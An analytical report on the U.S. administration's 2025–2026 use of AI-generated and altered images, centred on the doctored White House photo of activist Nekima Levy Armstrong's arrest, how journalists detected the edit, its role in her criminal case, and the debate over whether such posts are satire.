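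Such inventories may also be incomplete. Three years after the 2020 order, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that most of them were incomplete or inaccurate. The government tried to improve the process in 2024. DHS posted a revised inventory in July 2026, mostly adding information about how the department manages risk in "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a main basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. A video generator for publicity is unlikely to qualify. Valerie Wirtschafter, an AI researcher at the Brookings Institution, said the inventory gives a sense of what agencies "are willing and/or able to reveal", according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

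### The Labor Department's white workforce

In July 2025 the Labor Department began posting nostalgic posters of workers on social media. One promised to "Make America Skilled Again!" and another told viewers their nation needed them. Almost all the workers shown were white men. Only one of the posters described in TheGrio's *U.S. Labor Department’s social media messaging accused of not realistically portraying diversity* included a woman, who appeared next to a man in a hard hat. In 2024, 47% of American workers were women, 20% were Hispanic or Latino and 13% were Black.

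The campaign was part of an effort to get employers to hire Americans instead of foreign workers. Some of the posters promoted Project Firewall, the crackdown on H-1B visa abuse that the department launched in September, according to Denver7's *US Department of Labor's 'Americans First' social media campaign draws criticism*. These visas let companies bring in skilled workers from abroad.

The Labor Department's posters are probably AI-generated, but the evidence is weaker than for the alligators. The Washington Post wrote that they "appear to be AI-generated", in a story excerpted in NELP's *Labor Department Social Media Campaign Depicts a White Male Workforce*. Art experts and historians told the newspaper that the pictures imitated the painter Norman Rockwell, or government posters from New Deal America and fascist Europe. The designer Mirko Ilić told the newsletter Not-Ship that the posters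 were mainly AI work and called them "an unskilled product for an industry that is advertising skills". Commonweal reported that some of the Project Firewall images copy posters from the Second World War era, so AI may not account for the whole campaign. Courtney Parella, a department spokeswoman, questioned whether the images were AI-generated.

Parella also rejected the criticism about race, calling it "absurd" to turn posts celebrating American workers "into a race story". One critic, President Biden's former top labour adviser Seth Harris, said there was little evidence that the administration had increased the hiring of Americans, and accused it of "choosing racism over economic growth", according to an excerpt of the Post story published by Northeastern University's Burnes Center. Jimmy Williams Jr., president of the painters' union, said the department had repeatedly imitated "far-right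 and fascist imagery", according to The Latin Times.

The evidence that the department used AI on its website is firmer. On 19 August 2025 it launched a page celebrating American workers before Labor Day, with a large picture of a welder in front of a flag. The picture came from Adobe's stock library, where the listing said "Generated with AI", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Labor Department Launch Featured AI-Generated Worker*. By the next morning the department had replaced it with a picture of a different worker. Unlike most of the administration's other AI images, the welder looked like an ordinary photograph and involved no joke, so a visitor to the page would have had little reason to question it.

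Cabinet secretaries also used AI to promote themselves and their policies. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, shared an AI video of himself wrestling shirtless against someone dressed as a Twinkie, a packaged cream-filled cake. Wells reported in *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. posts bizarre AI video of himself* that the video, titled "MAHAMania: Snack Down", promoted his "Make America Healthy Again" campaign.

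### Real footage, old paintings and borrowed music

News stories about the administration's memes often discuss AI pictures alongside posts made from real footage or old art. One video from February 2025 showed immigrants in handcuffs and chains boarding a deportation flight. Its caption called it "ASMR", a genre of videos with soothing sounds. In another, the White House set footage of people boarding a deportation plane to the soundtrack of a British holiday advertisement. Jess Glynne, who sings the song in the advertisement, wrote that the post "honestly makes me sick".

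DHS also posted paintings. In July 2025 it shared John Gast's *American Progress* (1872), in which Native Americans and bison give way to white settlers moving west. The caption was "A Heritage to be proud of, a Homeland worth Defending". Stephen Aron, who directs the Los Angeles museum that displays the original, called the painting "a whitening vision of the West". Tricia McLaughlin, the DHS spokeswoman, defended it as one of the most historically significant paintings of its time. DHS also used a picture by a living artist, Morgan Weistling, who said the department had not asked his permission.

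It is harder to tell whether the retro recruitment posters were made with AI. A picture of Uncle Sam at a crossroads could be an old drawing, a new one or the output of an image generator, and viewers can't tell which from the style alone. NPR found that it was often unclear whether staff had made the images they posted.

Complaints about music are separate from the question of whether a video's images are real. At least five DHS and ICE videos disappeared from X after complaints from representatives of the rapper Jay-Z, the band MGMT and others. The Pokémon Company complained about a DHS video captioned "Gotta Catch 'Em All" that imitated its cartoons.

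### How the White House pressed ICE for content

The best evidence of White House influence over an agency's posts also mainly concerns real footage. The Washington Post reviewed thousands of internal ICE messages for an investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *‘It’s a war’*. The messages reveal much about the demand for arrest videos, but they are not evidence that ICE staff were generating pictures with AI.

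ICE's public affairs office had previously produced routine announcements and press releases. In Trump's second term, political appointees arrived with White House orders to focus on immigration and produce dramatic video. Camera crews went on raids, and staff ranked their posts by views and engagement. One early success, a May 2025 clip of agents pushing men to the ground outside a home improvement store in Baltimore, drew 2.1 million views in 13 hours. The White House reposted it as an "EPIC Takedown".

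The pressure to post increased on 10 June, during protests in Los Angeles against deportations. One official told colleagues that the White House wanted them to "flood social and traditional media with imagery of ICE arrests". A deputy assistant director asked whether they had enough material to post every half hour until midnight. ICE, which had posted three times on X earlier that day, then posted 38 times in 11 hours. Ten days later an official complained that the staff was very small and "they keep wanting more and more".

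McLaughlin told the Post that the White House had given DHS and ICE "autonomy" to create content. That may be true of much of their daily work, but it is hard to reconcile with the 10 June messages, in which officials describe specific instructions from the White House.

The messages also show how staff changed the impression a video gave without inventing anything in it. ICE's slogan "Worst of the Worst" implied that everyone arrested had a criminal record, but staff were not sure this was true after a night of more than 120 arrests around Houston in October. They instead wrote a caption about the danger of "illegal aliens" driving, and added a rap song without its label's permission. In May the White House had wanted changes to a video of a deportation flight from Texas. Emily Covington, who ran ICE's public affairs, asked whether someone could re-edit it so that the clips "don't feature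 tons of females". An official replied that a producer would cut the women out.

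## Altered photographs of real events

On 22 January 2026, two days after the first year ended, the White House posted a photograph on X of a real arrest, altered to make the arrested woman, Nekima Levy Armstrong, appear to be sobbing. She is not crying in the original. By contrast, the ICE officials who wanted women cut from a deportation video were selecting from footage of real events.

### The arrest and the two pictures

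Levy Armstrong is a civil rights lawyer and a former president of the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. On Sunday 18 January she helped lead a protest that interrupted a service at Cities Church in St. Paul, Minnesota. One of the church's pastors was then a high-ranking ICE official, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026). The protest took place during an immigration crackdown in the area, eleven days after an ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old mother.

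Federal agents arrested Levy Armstrong and two other activists, Chauntyll Louisa Allen and William Kelly, the following Thursday. That morning Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph on X of an officer leading Levy Armstrong away in handcuffs. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* describes her expression as neutral, while PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026) describes it as showing "detachment and defiance".

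About half an hour later, the White House account posted what looked like the same photograph, except that Levy Armstrong was crying and her skin looked darker. The post called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots". It did not disclose the edit, as Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) noted. Vice President JD Vance and press secretary Karoline Leavitt reposted the altered version, according to Blavity. Noem had posted the unaltered photograph, which became the best evidence that the White House's version was false, although some later commentary wrongly says she posted the altered one.

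When CBS News asked whether the photograph had been altered, the White House press office replied with a link to a post by Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director. Dorr complained about people who "reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes" and wrote, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." He had used almost the same words ten months earlier to defend the Ghibli-style cartoon of a crying woman. Abigail Jackson, a deputy press secretary, shared a post mocking the criticism.

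By calling the picture a meme, Dorr indirectly admitted that it was not a straightforward photograph, but he did not say what had changed, who had changed it or why. In a later email quoted in NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, a White House spokesperson said that the account "often posts memes to effectively communicate our message", but that pictures of immigration detainees Trump had shown reporters earlier that week "were not digitally altered". Because the edited pictures were not labelled, the public could rely only on the spokesperson's statement to tell which ones were genuine.

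### How journalists established the change

The simplest evidence comes from comparing the two pictures, which show the same scene with an obvious difference in Levy Armstrong's face. Two separate photographs of a moving group of people would not match so closely, so one picture is almost certainly an edited copy of the other.

The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* used image search engines to investigate which version came first, since comparing the two could not show this. The earliest copies found of the calm version were in two posts by Noem, and the earliest copy found of the tearful version was on the White House account. The searches do not cover everything online and cannot detect a picture sent privately, so they do not establish that a White House employee made the edit. However, they make it unlikely that the White House innocently picked up a fake already circulating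 in public.

Jordan Kushner, Levy Armstrong's lawyer, said he was at the arrest and that she was "calm, rational, and dignified". A defence lawyer is not a neutral witness, but the White House did not dispute his account in its replies. Levy Armstrong also released her own video of the arrest. Video is a useful check on a still photograph because a person can look calm in one frame and upset in the next.

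In the first of two technical tests, New York Times reporters ran both pictures through a Resemble.AI detector, which rated Noem's version real and found signs of manipulation in the White House's, according to the commentary *Beware*. Such detectors look for statistical traces that editing or generation tends to leave. They can miss a manipulated picture or flag a real one, and they cannot identify who made the changes. The result is more persuasive here because the two pictures were nearly identical and the detector flagged only one. If the lighting or X's image compression had triggered the detector, it would probably have flagged both.

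The reporters then asked two AI tools, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, to alter Noem's photograph. Both produced pictures nearly identical to the White House's. A person with no special skill could therefore have edited Noem's photograph with a widely available tool in the half hour between the two posts. The test cannot identify which tool the editor used, because both gave similar results.

The only test that might have identified the tool was a check for SynthID, the hidden watermark that Google's AI tools add to the images they produce. The Intercept ran the White House picture through Google's checker, which indicated that Google's AI had manipulated it, and the site published that finding on the day of the arrest. Google then asked for further tests, which gave inconsistent results, and in one of them the checker classified the tearful picture as authentic. Google told the site it was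 looking into the conflicting results but gave no explanation, although reporters asked several times. The Intercept changed its article and headline two days after publication.

The "authentic" result is not evidence that the photograph was real, because comparison with Noem's version had already ruled that out. A watermark checker reports only whether it found Google's mark. A missing mark is expected if the editor used Grok or ordinary editing software, but it is also possible if the editor used a Google tool and cropping or compression, for instance, later damaged the mark. Either the first reading was a false alarm or a later one missed a mark that was there. The case doesn't show which, and one photograph is too little evidence to judge how often SynthID fails, but the conflicting readings do show that a single one was not reliable enough for a headline.

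Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that it was not clear how the editor had altered the photograph but that AI was likely. His assessment still seems right. The evidence that someone altered the photograph is about as strong as such evidence can be, while the evidence that they used AI is good but indirect. Nobody has publicly established who altered it or which tool they used.

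The darker skin is harder to interpret than the tears. Kushner later complained about it in court, and Blavity also described it. The editor may have asked for it, or the software may have changed the skin tone while redrawing the face and nobody at the White House corrected it. It is impossible to tell which from the two pictures.

### The photograph in the criminal case

Levy Armstrong was a defendant in a federal case when the White House posted the picture, and the case was not strong at the start. The government wanted to charge her under the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act and a law against conspiring to violate people's constitutional rights. Congress passed the FACE Act in 1994 in response to violent protests at abortion clinics, but it also protects worshippers. Magistrate Judge Douglas Micko rejected the FACE Act charge against her and wrote "no probable cause"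 in the margin of the warrant, CBS News reported.

Prosecutors then went to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides in secret whether there is enough evidence for a charge. It returned an indictment on 29 January, a week after the White House post. According to Lawfare, this first indictment charged nine people with felonies under both laws. Prosecutors alleged that the protest had forced the service to end early, frightened most of the congregation into leaving and injured one person, though they did not say how that person was hurt. They added more defendants in February. There are now 38, and all have pleaded not guilty.

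On the day of the arrest, Kushner told CBS News that "by posting a fictitious picture they are prejudicing the potential jury pool". Jurors are supposed to decide a case on evidence the defence can challenge in court, but potential jurors could see this picture on social media without hearing any such challenge. The White House also treated the defendant as guilty in its caption.

Two defence lawyers with no stated role in the case gave The Intercept different views of how much the post could affect it. Jeffrey Lichtman thought the post could conceivably prejudice the case because the picture makes Levy Armstrong look "weak and scared", which some people may take as a sign of guilt. He said he would try to use it as evidence of a political prosecution, since in his view the White House controlled Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, who was responsible for the arrest. Ron Kuby said he would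 work to stop the White House from repeating the post, but that it was "not going to result in dismissal of charges" or any serious penalty from a judge. He was more outraged that the government had turned what he called a simple disorderly conduct case into a federal prosecution.

Kuby's prediction has held up so far. Courts routinely deal with publicity, for example by questioning potential jurors about what they have seen, and the picture would probably be only one of many things a Minnesota juror had seen about the protest. Lichtman's suggestion is closer to how the defence used the picture.

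About ten days after the arrest, Kushner filed a four-page request to ease the conditions of Levy Armstrong's release. She needed permission to travel to other states or countries and could not have a gun in her home, while the court placed no such restrictions on co-defendants released on 30 January. Most of the argument was about her background. She had lived in Minnesota for 23 years, had a family and two businesses there, and had no substantive criminal record. Kushner also cited the government's "nakedly obvious bad faith", including the White House picture, which he said falsely showed her crying and made her face darker. According to The New Republic's *White House's AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court*, he also pointed out that Bondi had posted the names and mugshots of 16 other protesters.

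The New Republic reported that, by Kushner's account, the government's conduct had already influenced the court's treatment of the co-defendants. The passage quoted in Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake* is more cautious. Kushner wrote only that "it is possible" that events after her release had influenced the court. In other words, he was guessing at the judge's reasons, and the filing is not evidence that the picture had changed a ruling. (The two outlets also disagree on whether he filed it over the weekend or on Monday 2 February.)

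Don Lemon, a co-defendant and former CNN anchor, has since cited a different White House post in seeking to have his charges dismissed. He says he was at the church to report on the protest for his YouTube show. Micko refused to approve his arrest in January, but the grand jury later indicted him. In *Don Lemon's Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution*, his lawyers argue that the government charged him to punish him for his journalism. They note that Trump called him a "loser" on 20 January, the day the government sought a warrant for his arrest. They also cite a White House post from 30 January, just after agents arrested him, that showed his picture beside the words "When life gives you lemons".

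Lemon's lawyers do not say that anyone altered that picture, but a mocking post can be evidence of the government's motive even if the image is genuine. The alteration in Levy Armstrong's case adds to that evidence because it suggests that someone wanted her to look humiliated and was willing to falsify a photograph to show it. But the White House is not the prosecutor, and a defendant who claims vindictive prosecution has to connect the people who made the post with the people who brought the charge. Lemon's lawyers have asked the judge to dismiss the charges or, failing that, to grant a hearing and access to evidence of the government's motives.

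The defendants have had more success with questions about the grand jury. In June 2026 Micko denied three requests for its records. Levy Armstrong and others objected, arguing in their *Joint Objection to Magistrate Judge's Order Denying Access to Grand Jury Material* (2026) that the indictment's wording made it likely that prosecutors had misled the grand jurors about the law. In July Micko partly granted a separate request by Georgia Fort, an independent journalist and co-defendant, according to the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *Judge Raises Integrity Concerns Over Grand Jury Case Against Georgia Fort* (2026).

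On 18 August, District Judge Laura Provinzino ordered the government to give her transcripts of what prosecutors, agents and witnesses had told the grand jury in January and February, along with any recordings played there. She wrote that she needed to review them privately to rule on the objections (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order for In Camera Review*, 2026). A former federal judge told Wild and Polantz that judges rarely grant such requests (*Judge in Don Lemon indictment asks to see grand jury records*). But Provinzino did not say she had found any misconduct, and her two-page order does not mention the photograph.

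By the start of September, lawyers had filed motions to dismiss the charges against every defendant, and many of the motions argued that the administration had unfairly singled out the protesters, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants file dozens of motions challenging charges* (2026). Lawyers also argued that the indictment describes no crime even if all of it is true, because chanting and standing in a church are not force, threats or a full blockade. The court held hearings on the motions in early November. After the first hearing, Levy Armstrong told reporters that the charges were "a clear targeted attack". The defendants were still seeking dismissal on 9 November, according to Hoggard's *Journalists Don Lemon, Georgia Fort seek dismissal* (2026), and no ruling had been reported by mid-November.

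The dispute is now partly about what Levy Armstrong said in the church. Prosecutors treated the words "the time for judgment has come" as a threat. In a filing on 10 November, her lawyers replied that the pastor, Jonathan Parnell, had instead told the grand jury that she said "judgment begins in the House of God", which he recognised as a quotation from the Bible, according to Burris in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*. Parnell also testified that she said she was a Christian. Levy Armstrong denies saying this, and her lawyers say none of the audio recordings they have includes it. If there is a trial, jurors may have to decide what real recordings of the protest show, after the White House has already published a false picture of a defendant.

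### Why a believable edit is different

The Ghibli-style cartoon and the altered photograph each showed an arrested woman in tears, and Dorr defended both as memes. Critics called the cartoon cruel, but nobody could have mistaken it for a photograph. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026) that calling the altered photograph a meme "certainly seems like an attempt to cast it as a joke", presumably to protect the White House from criticism for posting manipulated media. He found the photograph's purpose much more ambiguous than that of the earlier cartoons.

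Viewers already know enough to reject a fantasy such as the "King Trump" jet video, but that knowledge doesn't help them spot the change in the Levy Armstrong picture, because people often cry when they are arrested. NOTUS found the image highly realistic and said the change was apparent only when the two versions were viewed side by side.

The true parts of the picture also make the false part easier to believe. Anyone who checked the news that day would have found that agents had arrested Levy Armstrong and led her away in handcuffs, but could still have been wrong about the tears. Correcting that error required the original, which was easy to find because Noem, a member of Trump's cabinet, had posted it half an hour earlier. If she hadn't, critics would have had a weaker case, based on Kushner's account, a detector's rating and whatever Levy Armstrong's video showed.

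CBS News found that many people who commented on the post thought the image looked manipulated. Those it fooled were wrong about her expression but not about her arrest or the charges, which is a smaller error than believing in a nonexistent medbed programme. Still, her expression was the point of the post, since nothing else in Noem's photograph had needed changing. Farid said that such posts make it harder for people to trust anything the White House shares. This applies most to its real arrest photographs, which look just like the altered one.

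Two of Trump's own posts from later in 2026 raise the same problem, with less at stake for any one person. In September he posted a photograph with Xi Jinping, China's leader, in which an official appears to have been replaced by Natalie Harp, the aide who publishes many of his posts. In October he posted an image of a restored White House column. Both subjects are plausible, so a viewer would have little reason to question the images.

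The change to the Xi photograph is more serious for the historical record, because historians and reporters use pictures of diplomatic meetings to work out who was in the room. A viewer would have to know the missing official, or find another photograph of the same moment, to notice the substitution. The column is easier to check, since anyone with access to the White House can compare the picture with the building.

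## The case that the posts are satire or ordinary campaigning

Kaelan Dorr repeated a defence the White House had used since March 2025 when he answered complaints about the Levy Armstrong photograph by promising more memes. Officials argue that the posts are jokes, that viewers recognise them as jokes, and that the posts reach people who would never read a government press release. Some scholars who do not endorse the posts think Trump is using AI much as politicians have long used cartoons and campaign messages.

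### The administration's defence

On 11 July 2025, the White House wrote on X that nothing in the Constitution stopped it from posting "banger memes", meaning very good ones. On 20 July, six months into the term, it posted an illustration of a determined-looking Trump framed by eagles, fireworks and a cloud of cash. The caption said the winning, the deportations and the memes would all continue, according to the NPR report on Michigan Public's site. Trump posted the video depicting Obama's arrest the same day. When NPR sent questions about the memes, White House spokesperson Abigail Jackson replied that the White House "consistently posts banger memes" and mocked NPR.

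Trump and his allies have also defended the posts as humour. "They can't take a joke?" Trump said of the people who objected to the picture of him as pope, Tuquero reported. When the reporter pointed out that the official White House account had shared it too, he said, "Give me a break." Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, said of the jet video that Trump "is using satire to make a point" and is "not calling for the murder of his political opponents", according to Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025). Johnson had told a Democratic colleague that the sombrero video was not his style, but he later described it on CNN as something the president "meant as a joke", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

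Vice President JD Vance made the best argument that viewers can tell the posts are fake. During the shutdown, ABC News and CNN put the words "AI-Generated Image" over the altered footage of Hakeem Jeffries. Vance asked whether the networks did "really not realize" that Americans knew Jeffries had not come to the White House in a sombrero and a "black, curly, animated mustache", according to The New York Sun's *Sombrero Shutdown Strategy Emerges as GOP Mocks Democrats With Mariachi Memes*. He is surely right about the sombrero, but his argument does not cover the fake Chuck Schumer voice in the first video. Many viewers probably realized from the moustache that the whole video was a joke, but someone who only listened had just the script to judge by.

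The White House also defends the posts for their reach. Asked about Trump's AI imagery in October 2025, Liz Huston, the assistant press secretary, told The New York Times that no leader had used social media to speak directly to Americans "more creatively and effectively than President Trump". The Washington Post's *Inside the Trump White House’s relentless strategy to dominate news* (2025) describes how the White House posts on every platform to reach people who have tuned out the traditional press. After an analyst on Fox News called Trump a "political colossus", staff posted a captioned clip within 11 minutes.

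Dorr explained the approach further in an interview with Devlin (2025) for *Memer-in-Chief*, published by The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. He said that Trump was the first to work out how to talk to people who no longer believe "legacy institutions". He said the team tries to do the same, quickly and irreverently, and does not need an advertising executive to plan how a message should unfold. He also hoped the posts would give supporters "the tools to go start conversations in their communities". He recalled that people asked him during the first term to get Trump to calm down on Twitter, and said that now they "can't get enough of it".

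Tricia McLaughlin of the Department of Homeland Security defended her staff against the charge that they had abandoned the careful habits of earlier administrations. "They were irrelevant," she said of the old methods, which relied on press releases that few Americans saw, "and we've made it matter," according to the Washington Post investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In December 2025 the department posted Christmas-themed pictures, some AI-generated or edited, with captions such as "You're going ho ho home". McLaughlin said it would use "every tool at its disposal to keep the American people informed", according to Axios' *DHS shares Christmas-themed deportation memes* (2025). When WIRED raised the charge of cruelty, she replied that the media were the cruel ones for ignoring victims of murder, rape and trafficking, The Independent reported.

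McLaughlin has a point about the press releases, since a government that wants people to know its policy has to put it where they will see it. But this is a better argument for posting on social media than for inventing pictures. ICE's first viral success, the Baltimore arrest video, was real footage, and Huston answered a question about AI with a claim about social media in general. The best reason for using AI in particular is speed, because a small team can illustrate any story within minutes without a camera crew or an artist.

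The claim that the posts inform people is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they are only jokes. Billy McLaughlin, the White House's director of digital content until the summer of 2025, wrote in a farewell article that the memes were "not entertainment for entertainment's sake". He called the digital work "a frontline tool for shaping narratives, building momentum, and applying pressure", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Meme-Machine Quits as White House TikTok Flops*. The posts can be both funny and serious if they are, in Johnson's phrase, satire that makes a point, but then it is fair to ask whether the point is true. The sombrero video relied on the claim about health care for immigrants that Tuquero called false.

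### Conservative writers on taking a joke

The New York Sun treated the sombreros as a bargaining tactic. It argued that Democrats could gain from the shutdown only if it hurt, and that Republicans who were visibly enjoying themselves made it look less serious. Jeffries's anger helped Republicans, in the paper's view, because showing that the teasing bothered him invited more of it. The article did not predict an outcome, but suggested that every moment Republicans spent laughing improved Trump's chances.

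In the Spectator column *The sombrero memes will continue until morale improves*, Cockburn was delighted to live in a world "where Republicans are the ones with a sense of humor". The column also has the best evidence that some Republicans accept such jokes about themselves. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, had posted a picture of Johnson as a Minion, a small yellow henchman from the *Despicable Me* films. Johnson said he "thought it was hilarious" and advised Jeffries not to respond to such things.

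Weigel, a political reporter who does not defend the posts, found the same attitude among other conservatives. Vance laughed at Democratic memes that distorted his face, and conservatives made more of them. Before his assassination in September 2025, the activist Charlie Kirk used a *South Park* character that mocked him as his TikTok profile picture. So the complaint that Republicans can give mockery but not take it is unfair to at least some of them.

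Díaz's *Trump at Play*, an essay for The American Spectator, goes further and compares Trump's humour to Ronald Reagan's. Díaz calls it a blessing that so important a person can "laugh at himself and others". His examples are all live remarks and encounters, such as Trump spraying his own brand of perfume on the president of Syria, and he does not discuss AI images. The comparison is harder to extend to those images, because most of the AI posts on Trump's own account in 2025 flattered him or his administration, and most of the others degraded opponents. A viewer might see self-mockery in a picture of Trump as a muscular Jedi, but the picture also flatters him.

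### Scholars who see continuity

Joshua Tucker, who co-directs New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, told Chopra that Trump sees his time in office as "a nonstop political campaign" and uses the images, often alongside written posts, as one of many tools to continue it. But he also said it would "in many ways be desirable" for a president to stay away from AI-generated images.

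This fits what is known about Trump's own account. He used AI images to support his 2024 campaign, and they are a small part of what he posts. People who see only news coverage of the images might overestimate how much of his posting they make up.

The campaign explanation also accounts for posts that seem unlikely to win anyone over. Dennis Lennox, a Republican strategist in Michigan, told the Washington Examiner that elections now depend less on persuasion than on turnout, so a party needs cheap ways to keep its own voters enthusiastic. He compared the party's strength on social media with its dominance of talk radio a generation ago, though he saw a risk of "preaching to the choir". Doug Heye, a former communications director of the Republican National Committee, doubted there was any strategy and thought the posts were "more designed to make their friends laugh".

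Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame told AFP that edited pictures are now "commonplace in partisan politics", where people use them to humiliate opponents or exaggerate a point for supporters. "One could consider this the contemporary version of newspaper political cartoons," he said, but he saw "a notable lack of decorum" when such images came from official government channels. Deseret News (2025), a Utah newspaper, also called memes "the political cartoons of the modern era", because they are short, easy to understand and hard to forget.

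### Cartoons and doctored photographs before AI

Ridicule has been part of American politics from the start. *Sewer politics degrade presidential dignity*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recalls the election of 1800, when a journalist called John Adams a "repulsive pedant" and Adams's supporters answered in kind. The essay argues that the jet video is still worse, among other reasons because Trump posted it himself and aimed it at ordinary protesters, whereas in 1800 supporters insulted the candidates. It also claims that neither candidate was president at the time, but Adams was president and running for re-election. A sitting president's supporters have therefore used such insults before, although Adams did not deliver them himself.

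Many of the AI posts work like political cartoons. Nobody takes a drawing of a politician as a vulture literally. The "Chipocalypse Now" picture, the alligators in ICE caps and the "King Trump" jet also use exaggeration to show what the maker thinks of the subject. Their realistic finish makes little difference because the scenes are impossible or absurd.

Scheirer, however, was commenting on the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, which is closer to the doctored photographs that people made long before AI than to a cartoon. In the 1950 Senate race in Maryland, opponents of the Democrat Millard Tydings printed a picture that combined two photographs to make him seem to be listening to Earl Browder, a former leader of the American Communist Party. A Senate subcommittee condemned the publication even though the caption called the picture a composite. The best-known examples by governments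 are Soviet. After Nikolai Yezhov, Stalin's secret police chief, fell from power, censors removed him from a photograph that showed him walking beside Stalin.

These precedents show that AI did not create the problem, but they don't help the White House much. Few people now regard the Tydings picture as harmless fun, and unlike the White House's picture of Levy Armstrong, it had a caption that disclosed the editing.

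Going around the press is also an old practice, and this precedent helps Trump's defenders more. Joe Biden's White House had four digital staff members who worked with influencers and independent creators, partly to reach people who no longer followed mainstream media. Rob Flaherty, who led the effort, had the same rank as the press secretary, according to Axios' *Biden's digital strategy* (2023). By 2024 the Biden and Trump campaigns were using memes against each other, according to ABC News' *The politics of memes*. So both parties want the direct communication that Huston boasted about, even if Trump pursues it more aggressively.

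### AI imagery from rivals and other governments

Democrats have copied the style. Newsom's posts became more aggressive in 2025, imitating Trump's capital letters and insults, and he began adding AI-generated memes. On 1 October, while the sombrero videos were spreading, he posted two AI-edited videos that turned Vance and other Republicans into Minions, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes. In December he posted an AI video of Trump and two senior officials in handcuffs, with the line "It's cuffing season", a pun on a slang term for the months when single people look for a winter partner.

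The Democratic National Committee changed its tone too. NOTUS reported that its accounts shared memes of Vance with a swollen face and suggested that the defence secretary was posting while drunk. During the shutdown, Jeffries posted a distorted picture of Vance. But Weigel found many Democrats uneasy about Newsom's approach. Flaherty, a former strategist for Biden and Kamala Harris, told him that if you worry about damaging political norms, you will always approach such jokes with "a hitch in your swing".

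Newsom's handcuffs video is the closest match for Trump's video of Obama's arrest, which came out about five months earlier. Both show an invented scene of a political enemy in custody. If one is acceptable as satire, being an AI video of an arrest is not enough to make the other unacceptable.

The two videos differ because Newsom had no realistic way of having the president arrested, while Trump is in charge of the executive branch, including the FBI. Trump also posted his video after his intelligence director announced a criminal referral and before he himself accused Obama of treason. Obama could reasonably have taken the video as a threat as well as a joke, whereas Trump had much less to fear from Newsom's.

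Republicans in Congress also used AI video. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas posted an AI video of 44 Senate Democrats in sombreros, set to a parody of "Macarena". In mid-October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which raises money to elect Republican senators, released a 30-second AI advertisement in which Schumer appears to say that "every day gets better" for Democrats as the shutdown goes on. Schumer had said this to a newspaper, but the footage was fake. A tiny watermark in the corner disclosed the use of AI.

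The advertisement is an awkward case for both sides of the argument. It has a disclosure and a genuine quotation, which Trump's first sombrero video lacked, but it has no joke. Someone who missed the watermark would think that Schumer had said the words on camera, perhaps with the expression and tone that the software gave him. The advertisement is ordinary campaigning in the sense that a campaign committee made it for an election, but it is not satire.

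Foreign politicians use such images as well. New Lines' *Slopaganda Comes of Age* describes AI videos from India's 2024 elections that parodied Prime Minister Narendra Modi and others that recreated dead politicians. The New York Times found that politicians in other countries had used AI to depict futures they wanted voters to fear, such as classrooms overcrowded with immigrants. Henry Ajder, an AI consultant, told the newspaper that this was "an international, new form of political messaging". He said the images were usually absurd and clearly fake, but often carried a message.

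The United States is not the only country whose government posts AI-generated images of this kind. On 9 October 2025, the day before the Nobel committee announced the winner of the Peace Prize, the Israeli prime minister's X account posted one to flatter Trump, showing him wearing the medal with Benjamin Netanyahu beside him. Trump did not win, but he shared the picture on Truth Social on 12 October, and it drew more than 31,000 likes.

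Trump's defenders can truthfully say that other politicians post such images too. But the newsroom counts can't show whether others do so as often, because they cover Trump and, in one case, the White House, but not Newsom, the Democratic committee or foreign leaders. Most of the foreign and Democratic examples also come from candidates, parties or individual politicians. According to *Memes Control*, an essay from the Akademie der Künste, Berlin's arts academy, the change is that memes, often made with AI, now fill official government accounts as well.

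### Jokes from people in power

Mark O'Connell (2025), a columnist for The Irish Times, thinks Johnson misused the word satire. He wrote that for a president to satirise citizens who are protesting against him is a "self-evidently absurd inversion of the meaning and purpose of satire". On this view, satire is for people who have little other power, and a ruler who uses it on his subjects is doing something closer to bullying.

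This definition may be too strict. The R Street essay condemned the jet video as beneath the presidency but agreed with Johnson that it was "clearly satirical", and criticised television pundits for treating it as disinformation. The protesters had mockingly accused Trump of acting like a king, and the video showed him wearing a crown in reply. Some of his other targets were also powerful. Schumer and Jeffries led the opposition in Congress and could respond on television the same evening, as Jeffries did.

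The defence is much weaker for targets like the Guatemalan man whom the White House caricatured after his deportation, or the Dominican woman whose arrest it turned into a cartoon. They had no comparable audience, and the government that mocked them had also detained them. Officials usually reply by pointing to crime. Jackson told reporters that the White House account often highlights the deportation of "heinous criminal illegal aliens", and Dorr cited the woman's drug conviction. A conviction may justify an arrest, but ridicule isn't part of the sentence. Euronews (2025) quotes another defence of the cartoon, as a warning to people thinking of coming illegally: "Don't be the next cartoon!" That defence gives the cartoon a purpose, but more as deterrence than as humour.

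The comparison with campaigning is also weakest for official accounts. Trump has run for president three times, so it makes sense to see his feed as a continuing campaign, but the Labor Department and ICE do not seek election. Kristy Dalton, who heads a network of people who manage government social media accounts, told CNN that agencies try new ways to attract attention but typically avoid using such posts "to explain policy decisions".

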